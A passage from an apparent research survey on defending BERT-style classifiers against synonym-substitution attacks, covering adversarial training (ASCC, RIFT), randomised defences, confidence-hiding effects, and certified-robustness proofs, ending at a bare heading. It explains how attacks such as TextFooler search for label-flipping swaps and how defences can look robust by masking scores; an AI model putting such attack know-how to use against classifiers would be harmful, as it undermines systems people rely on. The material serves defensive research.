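There is, however, a point halfway between their vectors. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, used this fact in a method called adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC). If a word's substitution set, including the word itself, is s₁ to s_T, the method replaces the word's vector with a weighted mix:

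v̂ = w₁v(s₁) + w₂v(s₂) + … + w_T v(s_T), where every w is at least zero and they sum to one.

The set of all such mixes is the convex hull of the vectors. For three words, it is the triangle with their vectors at its corners. The program starts with initial weights and takes ten gradient steps towards the mixes that most disturb the prediction, adjusting every word at once.

Most mixes don't correspond to any real word, so a model could learn to resist them and still fail on actual swaps. ASCC therefore adds a penalty on the entropy of the weights, −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ, which pushes each mix towards a single substitute. Equal weights on three words have an entropy of 1.10, weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, and putting all the weight on one word gives zero. Without the penalty, a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS fell from 75.7% to 61.6%, although the difference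 under the genetic attack was only three points.

The table shows after-attack accuracy under the genetic attack for two older kinds of model. The second row gives results for an earlier method that trains on any disturbance of the word vectors up to a fixed size, whether or not it points towards a synonym.

| Training | Recurrent network, IMDB | Bag-of-words model, SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 28.8% |
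| Disturbances in any direction | 20.1% | 35.0% |
| ASCC | 79.0% | 76.3% |

Training on general perturbations helped only a little, while training on the permitted substitutes helped a great deal. Searching for the worst combination of substitutes also helped, at least for long texts. ASCC beat training on random combinations by 46.0 points on IMDB but by only 7.8 on SNLI, where the hypotheses allow far fewer combinations.

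ASCC updates the word vectors as well as the rest of the model, so Dong and colleagues could test the vectors separately. They froze the vectors from an ASCC-trained model and trained a new recurrent network on top in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for the same network with GloVe vectors. Vectors from a recurrent network also protected a convolutional one, which reached 71.9% instead of 8.6%.

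This is some of the clearest causal evidence available, because only the input vectors differed. It suggests that most of the weakness in these older models comes from vectors that place interchangeable words too far apart for the task. Dong and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with BERT. The same may not be true there, because each later layer changes a word's vector to suit its context.

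Applying the whole ASCC method to BERT raised accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

### RIFT and the forgetting hypothesis

Pre-training should give BERT plenty of knowledge about which words have similar meanings. In the paper on fine-tuning, Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning destroys some of this knowledge for two reasons. First, the altered texts are unlike anything in the pre-training data, so the weights have to change a lot to fit them. Second, adversarial fine-tuning takes several times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning, and the weights keep changing throughout.

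On IMDB, the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones grew steadily during training and was larger when β was higher. However, weights can move without the model losing useful features, so this distance alone does not show that the model forgot anything important.

Their remedy, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained model beside the one in training. Let S be the vector that the new model produces for a text, T the vector from the frozen copy, and Y the label. RIFT tries to maximise

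I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right trains the new model to produce a vector that predicts the label, and the second trains it to preserve what the frozen copy's vector contains beyond the label, such as whether a positive review praises the acting or the plot.

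Computing mutual information directly is impractical, so RIFT uses a matching task. The program takes N training texts with the same label and makes an altered version of each. From the new model's vector ŝᵢ for an altered text, it must pick out the frozen copy's vector tᵢ for the original of that text. The loss is

−log [ exp f(ŝᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(ŝᵢ, tⱼ) ],

where f is a learned similarity score. With four reviews, a score of 3 for the right match and 1 for each of the others gives the right match a probability of 0.71 and a loss of 0.34. Guessing would give a loss of 1.39. RIFT adds this loss, multiplied by a weight α, to the loss for adversarial fine-tuning.

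Using only texts with the same label keeps the task from conflicting with classification. If the task mixed positive and negative reviews, it would push all of them apart, while classification requires grouping the reviews in each class together. Mixing the labels lowered BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack by about one point on each dataset.

The comparison included two older ways to limit forgetting. One penalises distance from the pre-trained weights, and the other, Mixout, randomly resets weights to their pre-trained values during training. All the adversarial methods in the table use ASCC to find the altered texts.

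| BERT's training | IMDB, clean | IMDB, genetic | IMDB, PWWS | SNLI, clean | SNLI, genetic | SNLI, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 89.2% | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial | 74.6% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 79.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% |
| Adversarial, distance penalty | 76.6% | 73.9% | 69.1% | 78.4% | 75.2% | 72.6% |
| Adversarial, Mixout | 77.8% | 75.4% | 68.8% | 79.3% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
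| RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% | 80.5% | 77.5% | 74.3% |

Under the genetic attack on IMDB, training on substitutions added 36.7 points and RIFT's matching task added another 2.4. On SNLI, the gains were 35.6 and 1.8 points. Training on substitutions therefore produced about 94% of the total improvement on IMDB and 95% on SNLI, and preventing forgetting produced at most about 6%.

Even the smaller gain may not come entirely from better memory, because the matching task also trains the model to treat an altered text and its original alike. It does this by comparing the altered text in the new model with the original in the frozen copy. The two older methods, which only hold the weights near their starting values, changed accuracy under the genetic attack by between −0.9 and +0.6 points.

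These results concern forgetting caused by adversarial fine-tuning. They do not directly test whether forgetting during ordinary fine-tuning made BERT vulnerable. Dong and colleagues say that ordinary fine-tuning causes less forgetting, and adding the memory term to it raised RoBERTa's clean accuracy on IMDB by only about 0.3 points. A direct test would be to attack a model fine-tuned on unaltered texts with the memory term.

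### The cost on unaltered text

With RIFT, the genetic attack on IMDB succeeded on only about 1% of the reviews that BERT labelled correctly. But RIFT also raised BERT's error rate on ordinary reviews from 6.9% to 21.7%.

Whether RIFT is worthwhile depends on how many texts attackers alter. If all errors matter equally, the figures for the genetic attack imply that RIFT is worth using on IMDB only when attackers have altered more than about 27% of incoming reviews. For SNLI, the threshold is about 19%. Few ordinary services are likely to face attacks at that rate, though a spam filter might.

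The paper's figures for clean accuracy are not fully consistent. Its appendix gives 74.6% for BERT with adversarial fine-tuning on IMDB, slightly less than its 74.8% accuracy after the attack. Another table gives 78.1% for what should be the same model. If the higher figure is right, RIFT itself adds 0.2 points to clean accuracy instead of 3.7.

Part of the loss in accuracy probably comes from the substitution sets. If the list offers "tolerable" for "good", the training penalises BERT for changing its label probabilities when one word replaces the other, although the difference in meaning matters in a film review. The ASCC experiments included an extreme version, which merged all words linked by any chain of substitutes. No permitted swap could then change the predicted label, but accuracy was only 71.3%, with or without an attack.

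In NLI, some of the apparent gain may come from models learning to ignore changes in meaning. A model that learns to keep "entailment" when "kid" becomes "girl" in the hypothesis will score higher after an attack, even though the correct label is now neutral. No one relabeled the altered pairs in these experiments, so it is unknown how much of the rise from 40.1% to 77.5% on SNLI reflects real protection.

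Clean accuracy need not fall this much. Dong and colleagues chose β and the stopping point to maximize after-attack accuracy, and a lower β would have reduced clean accuracy less. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, training on low-frequency substitutions lowered BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB by less than one point.

### Random substitutions

Hauser and colleagues tested how much protection BERT would gain just from training on the kind of words that attacks insert. They used gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most in each training text, excluding function words. They replaced each of these words with a random neighbour among the counter-fitted vectors, with a minimum similarity of 0.5, and trained BERT on both the original and the altered texts.

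Distant neighbours are more likely to be picked because attacks favour them too. The probability of picking a candidate is proportional to one minus its similarity, so candidates with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have chances of 11%, 33% and 56%. The procedure does not search for damaging combinations.

In a second step, at test time, the program makes eight copies of the incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each at random, adds up the model's raw scores for each label over the eight copies, and chooses the label with the highest total. The table shows TextFooler's success rate against each version of BERT.

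| Defence | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, attack success | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 90.5% | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Random substitutions in training | 97.1% | 29.8% | 94.8% | 52.4% |
| Averaging only | 94.5% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 10.3% |
| Both | 96.6% | 4.4% | 93.8% | 3.9% |

Training on random substitutions removed two-thirds of the successful attacks on Yelp with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and it took nine hours. A method that generated new attacks on the texts during training took 108 hours and still left a 59.5% attack success rate. That method comes from *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), which also describes a way to train BERT's encoder to give similar vectors to a text and its altered version. The Yelp comparison is not quite fair,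 because Hauser and colleagues stopped the slower training early to save computing time. On AG News, where they trained it for longer, the slower method left a lower attack success rate (34.5%) than random substitutions did.

The training plausibly helped by exposing BERT to unfamiliar words. The median substitute that TextFooler used on Yelp occurred 19 times in the training set, while the median original word occurred 4,240 times. But BERT-Attack's substitutes were nearly as common as the words they replaced, with a median of 3,398 occurrences, and the same training cut its success rate on Yelp from 49.5% to 16.5%. The comparison is imperfect because these success rates come from a version of BERT-Attack with a limit on word similarity. Still, it suggests that BERT also learned something about common words in unusual contexts.

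Training on random substitutions also protected BERT against more plausible swaps. When TextFooler had to keep similarity to at least 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences, it succeeded on 11.1% of Yelp reviews against ordinary BERT and on 2.9% after this training.

The figures for averaging need more caution because the attack did not take averaging into account. TextFooler searched for swaps that fooled the model without averaging, and Hauser and colleagues then checked how many of those texts still fooled it with averaging. They acknowledge this limitation and expect that attacking the whole system would still be hard, but they did not test it. The 4.4% therefore measures how easily random changes undo an attack, not how often an attacker who targeted the whole system would succeed.

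Averaging does give a clue to the cause, though, because it reversed more than nine in ten of the successful attacks on Yelp without any change to BERT's weights. Most of the altered reviews must still have contained enough evidence for the right label, and each error depended on one particular combination of words.

### ADFAR

Bao and colleagues also use random replacement, but only for texts that their system flags as altered. The system, Anomaly Detection with Frequency-Aware Randomization (ADFAR), adds a second output to BERT that predicts whether someone has altered the text. If it predicts no alteration, BERT classifies the text as usual. Otherwise, the program takes up to about 30% of the words, starting with rare ones, and replaces them with common words that have similar counter-fitted vectors. BERT then classifies the result. Training includes TextFooler's altered texts and randomised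 versions of the data.

Adding the parts one at a time gave these results under TextFooler.

| System | MR, clean | MR, after attack | SST-2, clean | SST-2, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 16.9% | 93.1% | 39.8% |
| With altered texts in training | 85.6% | 34.6% | 92.6% | 48.8% |
| With random replacement as well | 85.0% | 72.8% | 90.6% | 82.6% |
| With the detector as well (ADFAR) | 86.6% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 73.8% |

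Random replacement contributed much more protection than the altered training texts did. The detector brought clean accuracy back up but reduced some of that protection. On MultiNLI, the complete system raised after-attack accuracy from 11.3% to 67.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

Bao and colleagues chose how much random replacement to use at test time partly to disrupt the attack. TextFooler compares the model's confidence before and after each swap, and random replacement adds noise to both measurements. An attacker could submit each version several times and average the results, but the standard attacks used in the tests don't do this. Some of the improvement may therefore come from disrupting the attack's search rather than from reducing the number of mistakes it could find.

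### Defences that only hide the confidence scores

A simple experiment shows how large this effect can be. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided a classifier's raw scores by a positive number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This never changes which label has the highest score, so the classifier makes the same prediction on every text.

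A low temperature makes the probabilities extreme. Suppose the correct label leads by 3 points on the original text and by 1 point after the attack deletes "superb". At T = 1, its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73, a drop the attack can use to identify the word as important. At T = 0.05, the leads become 60 and 20, and both probabilities differ from 1 by less than one part in 100 million.

The victim model was DeBERTa, a later BERT-style encoder, and the dataset was MR. Lowering the temperature left all the model's mistakes in place but kept the attacks from finding them, which raised accuracy from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.4% to 59.3% under PWWS.

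Some training methods have the same effect by accident. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the gradients to a standard size during training, without using adversarial examples, the model became almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction, and its accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.2%. An attacker who rescales the confidence scores can remove most of these gains. Raina and colleagues recommend including such an attacker in every test of a defence. The results for RIFT, ADFAR and random substitutions come from attacks without this adjustment.

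Their experiments also cast doubt on how far ASCC's protection extends. Without the change to the gradients, ASCC left DeBERTa with 15.1% accuracy under TextFooler, slightly worse than no defence. Dong and colleagues trained their models on the same substitution sets that the attack later used, whereas TextFooler draws on a longer list of neighbours. The studies also differ in model, dataset and settings, and ASCC hardly lowered DeBERTa's clean accuracy, which may mean the training was milder. Even so, a model trained to resist one list of substitutes may not resist another.

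### Keeping more of the pre-trained model

Another group of experiments changes how fine-tuning uses the pre-trained model, which is closer to the question that RIFT leaves open. Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer with random weights. Early in training, error signals pass through this random layer before reaching BERT's pre-trained layers, where they may disturb already useful features.

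Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, trained the classifier without the new layer. They added a phrase such as "This movie is" and a mask symbol to each review, and had the model fill in the mask as in pre-training. A higher score for words such as "great" counted as a positive label. They still trained all the weights on the full dataset. The table gives results for RoBERTa under TextFooler.

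| Method | SST-2, clean | SST-2, after attack | AG News, clean | AG News, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer | 93.6% | 40.2% | 94.5% | 42.9% |
| New output layer, adversarial training | 93.6% | 44.0% | 94.4% | 47.7% |
| Prompt | 93.9% | 46.9% | 94.3% | 51.5% |
| Prompt, adversarial training | 93.8% | 53.8% | 94.4% | 62.7% |

The adversarial training here adds a single perturbation to the word vectors and does not use synonym lists, so it is much weaker than ASCC. Even so, it is notable that the prompt alone did better than adversarial training with a new layer.

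Raman and colleagues then investigated why prompts improve robustness. Prompts gave no clear advantage to a model without pre-training, so the benefit depends on features learned during pre-training. Adding untrained weights to the prompted model made it much less robust, and removing a large random matrix from the standard model's output layer made that model more robust. The choice of answer words made little difference, and even "jack" and "jill" worked about as well as words that described the classes.

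These results support a modest version of the forgetting hypothesis, in which the usual way of attaching a classifier does some avoidable damage. That damage explains only part of the weakness, because TextFooler still fooled the prompted model on about half of the SST-2 texts it had labelled correctly. In some of those cases the model's new label was probably not a mistake, since people in the same study were also less accurate on altered texts than on the originals.

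A more direct test is to freeze the pre-trained layers. *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters* (2021) describes inserting small trainable layers (adapters) into each block of BERT while keeping the original weights fixed. On SST-2, PWWS succeeded less often against BERT with adapters than without them. The adapters also had extra training on unlabelled text from the task, but the comparison covered both models over that stage, so freezing is a reasonable explanation for the difference.

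Adversarial training can still help when the pre-trained model is frozen. Prefix-tuning keeps that model fixed and trains only some extra vectors placed before the input. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) reports that adversarial training made prefix-tuned classifiers more robust and more accurate on unaltered text, although training took far longer. These gains suggest that the frozen layers do not already contain everything needed to resist synonym swaps.

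### BERT compared with RoBERTa

RoBERTa differs from BERT mainly in its pre-training, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what better pre-training contributes. The first four rows come from Dong and colleagues and the last two from Bao and colleagues. All the models were fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

| Dataset and attack | BERT, after attack | RoBERTa, after attack |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic | 38.1% | 42.1% |
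| IMDB, PWWS | 40.7% | 45.6% |
| SNLI, genetic | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| SNLI, PWWS | 19.4% | 20.4% |
| MR, TextFooler | 16.9% | 30.4% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 39.8% | 37.4% |

RoBERTa did better than BERT in five of the six comparisons, but usually by five points or less. Training on substitutions added at least 28 points for each model under the genetic attack. More pre-training on ordinary text seems to help much less than training on the substitutions themselves.

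After RIFT, BERT was more accurate than RoBERTa under the genetic attack on IMDB (77.2% to 73.5%), but RoBERTa was more accurate on SNLI (83.5% to 77.5%). RoBERTa lost less clean accuracy on both datasets. Dong and colleagues changed RoBERTa's tokenizer so that each word became exactly one token, which may have affected its results.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent results suggest that the problem remains. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a benchmark from January 2025, compares seven training methods on BERT-base. On SST-2, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of ordinary BERT from 91.5% to 6.6%. With six of the seven methods, accuracy after the attack was still only 8.6% to 15.5%. Three of those six train on disturbances of the word vectors without a list of synonyms, an approach that also gave weak results in the ASCC experiments.

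The seventh method, TTSO, reached 41.6% with a clean accuracy of 91.7%. That would be a large gain without lowering clean accuracy, but a defence can also produce a jump this large by hiding its confidence scores. Researchers would need to test TTSO with rescaled scores before attributing the gain to fewer mistakes.

Defences are hard to compare across papers because the accuracy of ordinary BERT under attack varies between them. Under TextFooler, ordinary BERT kept 6.6% accuracy on SST-2 in the benchmark, but 39.8% in the tests by Bao and colleagues. A defence that reaches 40% could be a major improvement in the first study and almost none in the second.

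Researchers are still proposing new methods. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares its defence with eleven others on BERT, again using TextFooler. *S-GBT* (2026) is part of the work on certified training, which aims to prove that no permitted swap can change the label.

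## Proofs that no allowed substitution changes the label

If a program can prove that no permitted combination of substitutes changes a text's correct label, every attack that keeps to the same substitution sets will fail on that text. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that have both a correct label and such a proof. It is a lower limit on the classifier's worst-case accuracy, while after-attack accuracy is only an upper limit.

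The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the after-attack accuracy. If these are 60% and 70%, then for 10% of the texts the attack found no substitution that changes the label, and the program found no proof that none exists. Some of those texts may be safe, since a proof method can fail even when no allowed substitution changes the label.

### Trying every version

If a computer can try every permitted version of a text, it can establish whether any of them changes the label. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for a small convolutional network on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. They took synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and allowed up to three swaps per sentence, which gave at most 5,136 versions of any sentence. The table compares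 the exact results with those of HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients. The last row shows a training method based on intervals, which the next part explains.

| Training | Clean accuracy | After HotFlip | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Random substitutions | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Interval | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

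HotFlip came within about two points of the exact figure in every row, so an attack can give a good estimate when there are few versions to search. Its estimate was poor when Huang and colleagues allowed typing errors instead of synonyms, which gave some sentences over 1.4 million versions. In that test, an adversarially trained model kept 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip, but its exact worst-case accuracy was 25.8%.

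Trying every version also found mistakes that HotFlip had missed. Replacing "provides" with "gives" in "hollywood too rarely provides" changed the label from positive to negative, although the two words mean the same there. Even so, the ordinary network lost only 15 points in the worst case. BERT loses far more in most attack studies, but those studies used different models and usually allowed more swaps from looser lists.

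Exhaustive checks are still useful for testing other methods of proof. On SST-2 and AG News, *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) compares a brute-force check with its own method of proving that no single-character edit changes the label. With both methods, the texts that passed were longer on average than those that failed, probably because one character matters less in a long text.

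SNLI would suit this approach well. An average hypothesis has about 1,800 versions, so the 9,824 test pairs would need roughly 18 million predictions, or five hours at a thousand per second. A few long hypotheses could add a lot to that. None of the certification studies described here reports an exact figure for SNLI.

### Interval bound propagation

Film reviews have far too many versions to try. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give a median of 10³¹ for IMDB and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. They and Huang and colleagues both turned to interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition that calculates a range for every number inside the network. The version of Jia and colleagues works as follows:

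1. For each word, take the vectors of the word and all its permitted substitutes. Record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. Where a layer computes a weighted sum, find its lowest value by using the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. Do the reverse for the highest value.
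3. Where a layer applies a function that never decreases, apply it to both ends of the range.
4. Where the network multiplies two uncertain numbers, calculate the four products of their end points and keep the lowest and the highest.
5. At the output, compare the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label still wins, no permitted version can change it.

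Step 1 handles each word separately, which avoids the exponential growth in the number of combinations, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out.

In an invented example, a classifier reads the two-word review "superb ending" and represents each word as a vector of two numbers. It adds up the words' first numbers, subtracts their second numbers, and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero.

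| Word | First number | Second number | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| excellent | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| wondrous | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| ending | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| finale | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first three words can replace each other, and so can the last two. Of the six possible reviews, "wondrous ending" has the lowest score, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so all six are positive.

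The interval method does not find this proof. The box for "superb" runs from 1.0 to 2.0 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.9 in the second. The box for "ending" runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.1 to 0.6. The lowest possible score is therefore

1.0 + 0.2 − 0.9 − 0.6 = −0.3.

This combines the first number of "wondrous" with the second number of "excellent", and no word has both. If training moved the second number of "excellent" from 0.9 to 0.4, the top of that range would fall to 0.5, the value for "superb". The lowest possible score would then rise to 0.1, and the proof would succeed.

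### Training a model to be provable

Certified training makes changes of this kind on purpose. Let L be the ordinary loss on a text and U the highest loss that the intervals allow. Jia and colleagues minimised

(1 − κ) · L + κ · U,

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the worst case. They began with very small boxes and widened them gradually, since starting at full size cost their convolutional network about five points of certified accuracy. They also passed each word vector through a trainable layer before drawing the box, so that training could move interchangeable words into a compact box. Without this arrangement, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the IMDB reviews they used for development.

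The substitution sets were close to those of the genetic attack, including its language-model check. The table gives results for a convolutional network on IMDB and a bag-of-words model on SNLI. The bag-of-words model adds up word vectors without regard to order.

| Dataset | Training | After the genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB | Random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
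| IMDB | Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI | Random substitutions | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI | Certified | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The paper's summary gives these accuracies under attack as 8% and 41% for ordinary training and 75% on both datasets for certified training. The guaranteed accuracies are 74.2% and 72.7%, close enough to 75% to show that the attack missed few vulnerable examples and the proof failed on few robust ones.

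For the other models, the upper and lower limits on worst-case accuracy are too far apart to be very useful. For the SNLI model trained on random substitutions, it could be from 7.7% to 68.5%. The true figure may well be near the top, because a hypothesis allows so few substitutions. Testing every allowed version of each hypothesis would give the exact figure.

Obtaining the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Training took two to four times as long, but certifying 1,000 reviews then took five seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack.

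The attack's remaining successes against the certified network were mostly on borderline reviews. Before the substitutions, that network had been more than 70% confident in the correct label on only 14% of the reviews that the attack flipped, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

### Why the intervals fail on BERT

The other models in the study were a recurrent network and Decomposable Attention, a pre-BERT model for NLI. All these models were much smaller than BERT. Depth is a problem because each range is computed without accounting for how the numbers depend on one another, and the resulting errors multiply from layer to layer.

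Suppose two numbers, u and v, can each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes u + v and u − v, and the intervals correctly give −2 to 2 for both. The next layer computes half the sum of these two results, which is u, and half their difference, which is v. The true ranges are again −1 to 1, but the intervals treat u + v and u − v as unrelated, so they allow both to be 2 at once and give −2 to 2. Every such pair of layers doubles the width, so after 12 layers the intervals are 64 times as wide as the true ranges.

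BERT's attention mechanism makes this worse. It computes each word's weight from products of uncertain numbers, which it then passes through a softmax. If the scores of two words can each lie anywhere between −5 and 5, the weight of either word can be anything from 0.00005 to 0.99995, so the intervals allow the model to attend almost entirely to either one.

Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen with depth, and Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) confirmed this for BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. They tried interval training on BERT but reported "N.A." because the bounds were too loose to use. The method also doesn't match BERT's input, because it draws one box per word, while BERT may split a substitute into several pieces and so shift the position of every later piece.

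This failure is specific to intervals. Linear relaxation methods, another family that Zhao and colleagues mention, bound each number by linear functions of the input, which preserves some dependencies.

### Voting over random synonyms

Randomized smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs. It runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most frequent label. If an attacker's substitution barely changes the collection of random copies, it can only slightly change the share of copies that receive each label.

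Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied this idea to synonyms. Each word has a substitution set, from which the attacker may choose, and a larger perturbation set, from which the program draws random replacements. Let oᵢ be the smallest share of the i-th word's perturbation set that any of its permitted substitutes also has in its own set. No attack can then change the probability of any label in the vote by more than

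D = 1 − o₁ · o₂ · … · o_L,

where L is the number of words. The label is safe if its probability exceeds that of the runner-up by more than 2D.

Suppose three words in a review have substitutes and each overlap is 0.95. Then D = 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, so the winning label needs a lead of at least 0.285. With 14 such words, D exceeds 0.5, so no lead is large enough. Proofs for long reviews therefore need perturbation sets that overlap almost completely.

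Ye and colleagues do this by following chains of synonyms. A word's perturbation set contains every word that a chain can reach, or the K nearest if there are more than K. All the words in a chain of at most K words share one perturbation set, so the smoothed classifier can't distinguish them, and swapping them doesn't change the vote. A large K lowers clean accuracy for the same reason, as these results for a convolutional network on IMDB show.

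| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35% with BERT. Ye and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed except for the top layer, which they trained on randomly altered reviews. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the same BERT on the same text. It is also statistical, because the program estimates the probabilities from a sample. Ye and colleagues describe a test with a chosen error rate, such as 1%.

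### Adding noise to an internal vector

Zhao and colleagues combine intervals with smoothing in a system called CISS. A small convolutional encoder, shallow enough for the intervals to be useful, turns the text into a vector. The intervals give the greatest distance R that any permitted set of swaps can move this vector. CISS then makes many copies of the vector, adds Gaussian noise to each, and passes them through a decoder to BERT, which predicts a label for each copy.

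If the winning label has a probability of at least p under this noise, it cannot change for any vector within a distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, the value used in the main experiments, p = 0.98 gives a safe distance of 2.05. A text with R = 1.7 would pass and one with R = 2.3 would not.

The program uses 50 noisy runs to choose the label and 30,000 to estimate p. It sets the lower limit on p so that each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 30,000 runs give that label, the lower limit is about 0.9998, so the method cannot certify distances above about 3.5.

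Zhao and colleagues used Jia and colleagues' substitution sets to compare the methods, but left out the language model that removed implausible swaps. The attack in the table is ASCC. The mixtures it finds were converted to real words.

| Method | Yelp, certified | Yelp, after attack | IMDB, certified | IMDB, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | – | 50.09% | – | 5.68% |
| Intervals, convolutional network | 83.81% | 84.45% | 68.60% | 74.80% |
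| SAFER, BERT | 80.63% | 80.63% | 69.20% | 69.20% |
| CISS, encoder with BERT | 90.58% | 91.72% | 76.45% | 78.29% |

CISS has the highest certified accuracy on both datasets, less than two points below its accuracy under attack. SAFER's certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are identical, which is surprising because accuracy under attack is usually at least slightly higher.

SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB is 18 points lower here than in the original paper, probably mainly because the list of substitutes is longer and links many more words into chains. Jia and colleagues found that following every chain in their own list would put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A smoothed classifier that replaces words at random from such a group loses much of the information it needs to judge a review.

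The proof for CISS covers the encoder, the noise, the decoder and BERT together. BERT receives the output of a small network instead of the original words, so the proof does not apply to a sentiment classifier already fine-tuned in the usual way.

### Growth bound matrices

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, from July 2025, limits how sensitive a network is to its inputs. Its growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and input j, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. If a swap changes input j by δⱼ, output i can change by at most

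Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

For example, with rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and changes of 0.4 and 1.0, the output can move by at most 0.4. The training loss includes the sum of the entries in M, so training makes the network less sensitive. The paper derives formulas for convolutional networks, for the LSTM (a kind of recurrent network) and for S4, a newer design for long sequences.

The paper claims 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval training. These figures match its results for a recurrent network under the particle swarm attack, where its method kept 84.3% accuracy and interval training kept 67.6%. The 84.3% therefore appears to be an upper limit on certified accuracy, not a guarantee. Under the PWWS attack, the same network kept only 76.8%.

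Lower sensitivity does not ensure robustness either. Halving all of a network's outputs would halve every entry in M, but it would also halve the correct label's lead, and no prediction would change. A proof has to compare the possible change in the outputs with that lead for each text.

The method kept clean accuracy on IMDB at about 90%, and a pass through the training data took 25 seconds for the recurrent network, compared with nearly five minutes for interval training. In a test with BERT on 500 IMDB reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 90.6%, up from 10.3% without a defence. But in that test BERT supplied word vectors to another network, and the paper has no formula for BERT's own layers. The result also needs the same check with rescaled confidence scores as other defences.

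### Certificates for larger models

Smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so it can also work for models too large for other methods. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for this reason.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies a form of smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, an older model. The method first has a language model shorten the text to its most informative words. It then makes 1,000 versions by hiding random words and filling the gaps with similar ones, discards versions whose meaning seems to differ from the rest, and counts how often ChatGPT gives each label. From these counts it calculates, with 95% confidence, how many words someone could change without changing the majority label. The average was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for plain masking with the same shortening step.

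These certificates depend on some doubtful assumptions. The proof requires the program to fill in the same words whether or not the attacker has changed the hidden word. This will often be untrue if the program looks up synonyms of the hidden word, as the description suggests. The formula also multiplies the attacker's possible influence by a stability factor between 0 and 1, so setting this factor too low would produce false certificates. Finally, the guarantee covers only the shortened text, and a swap in the full text might change which words the first step keeps.

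### The substitution list behind the proof

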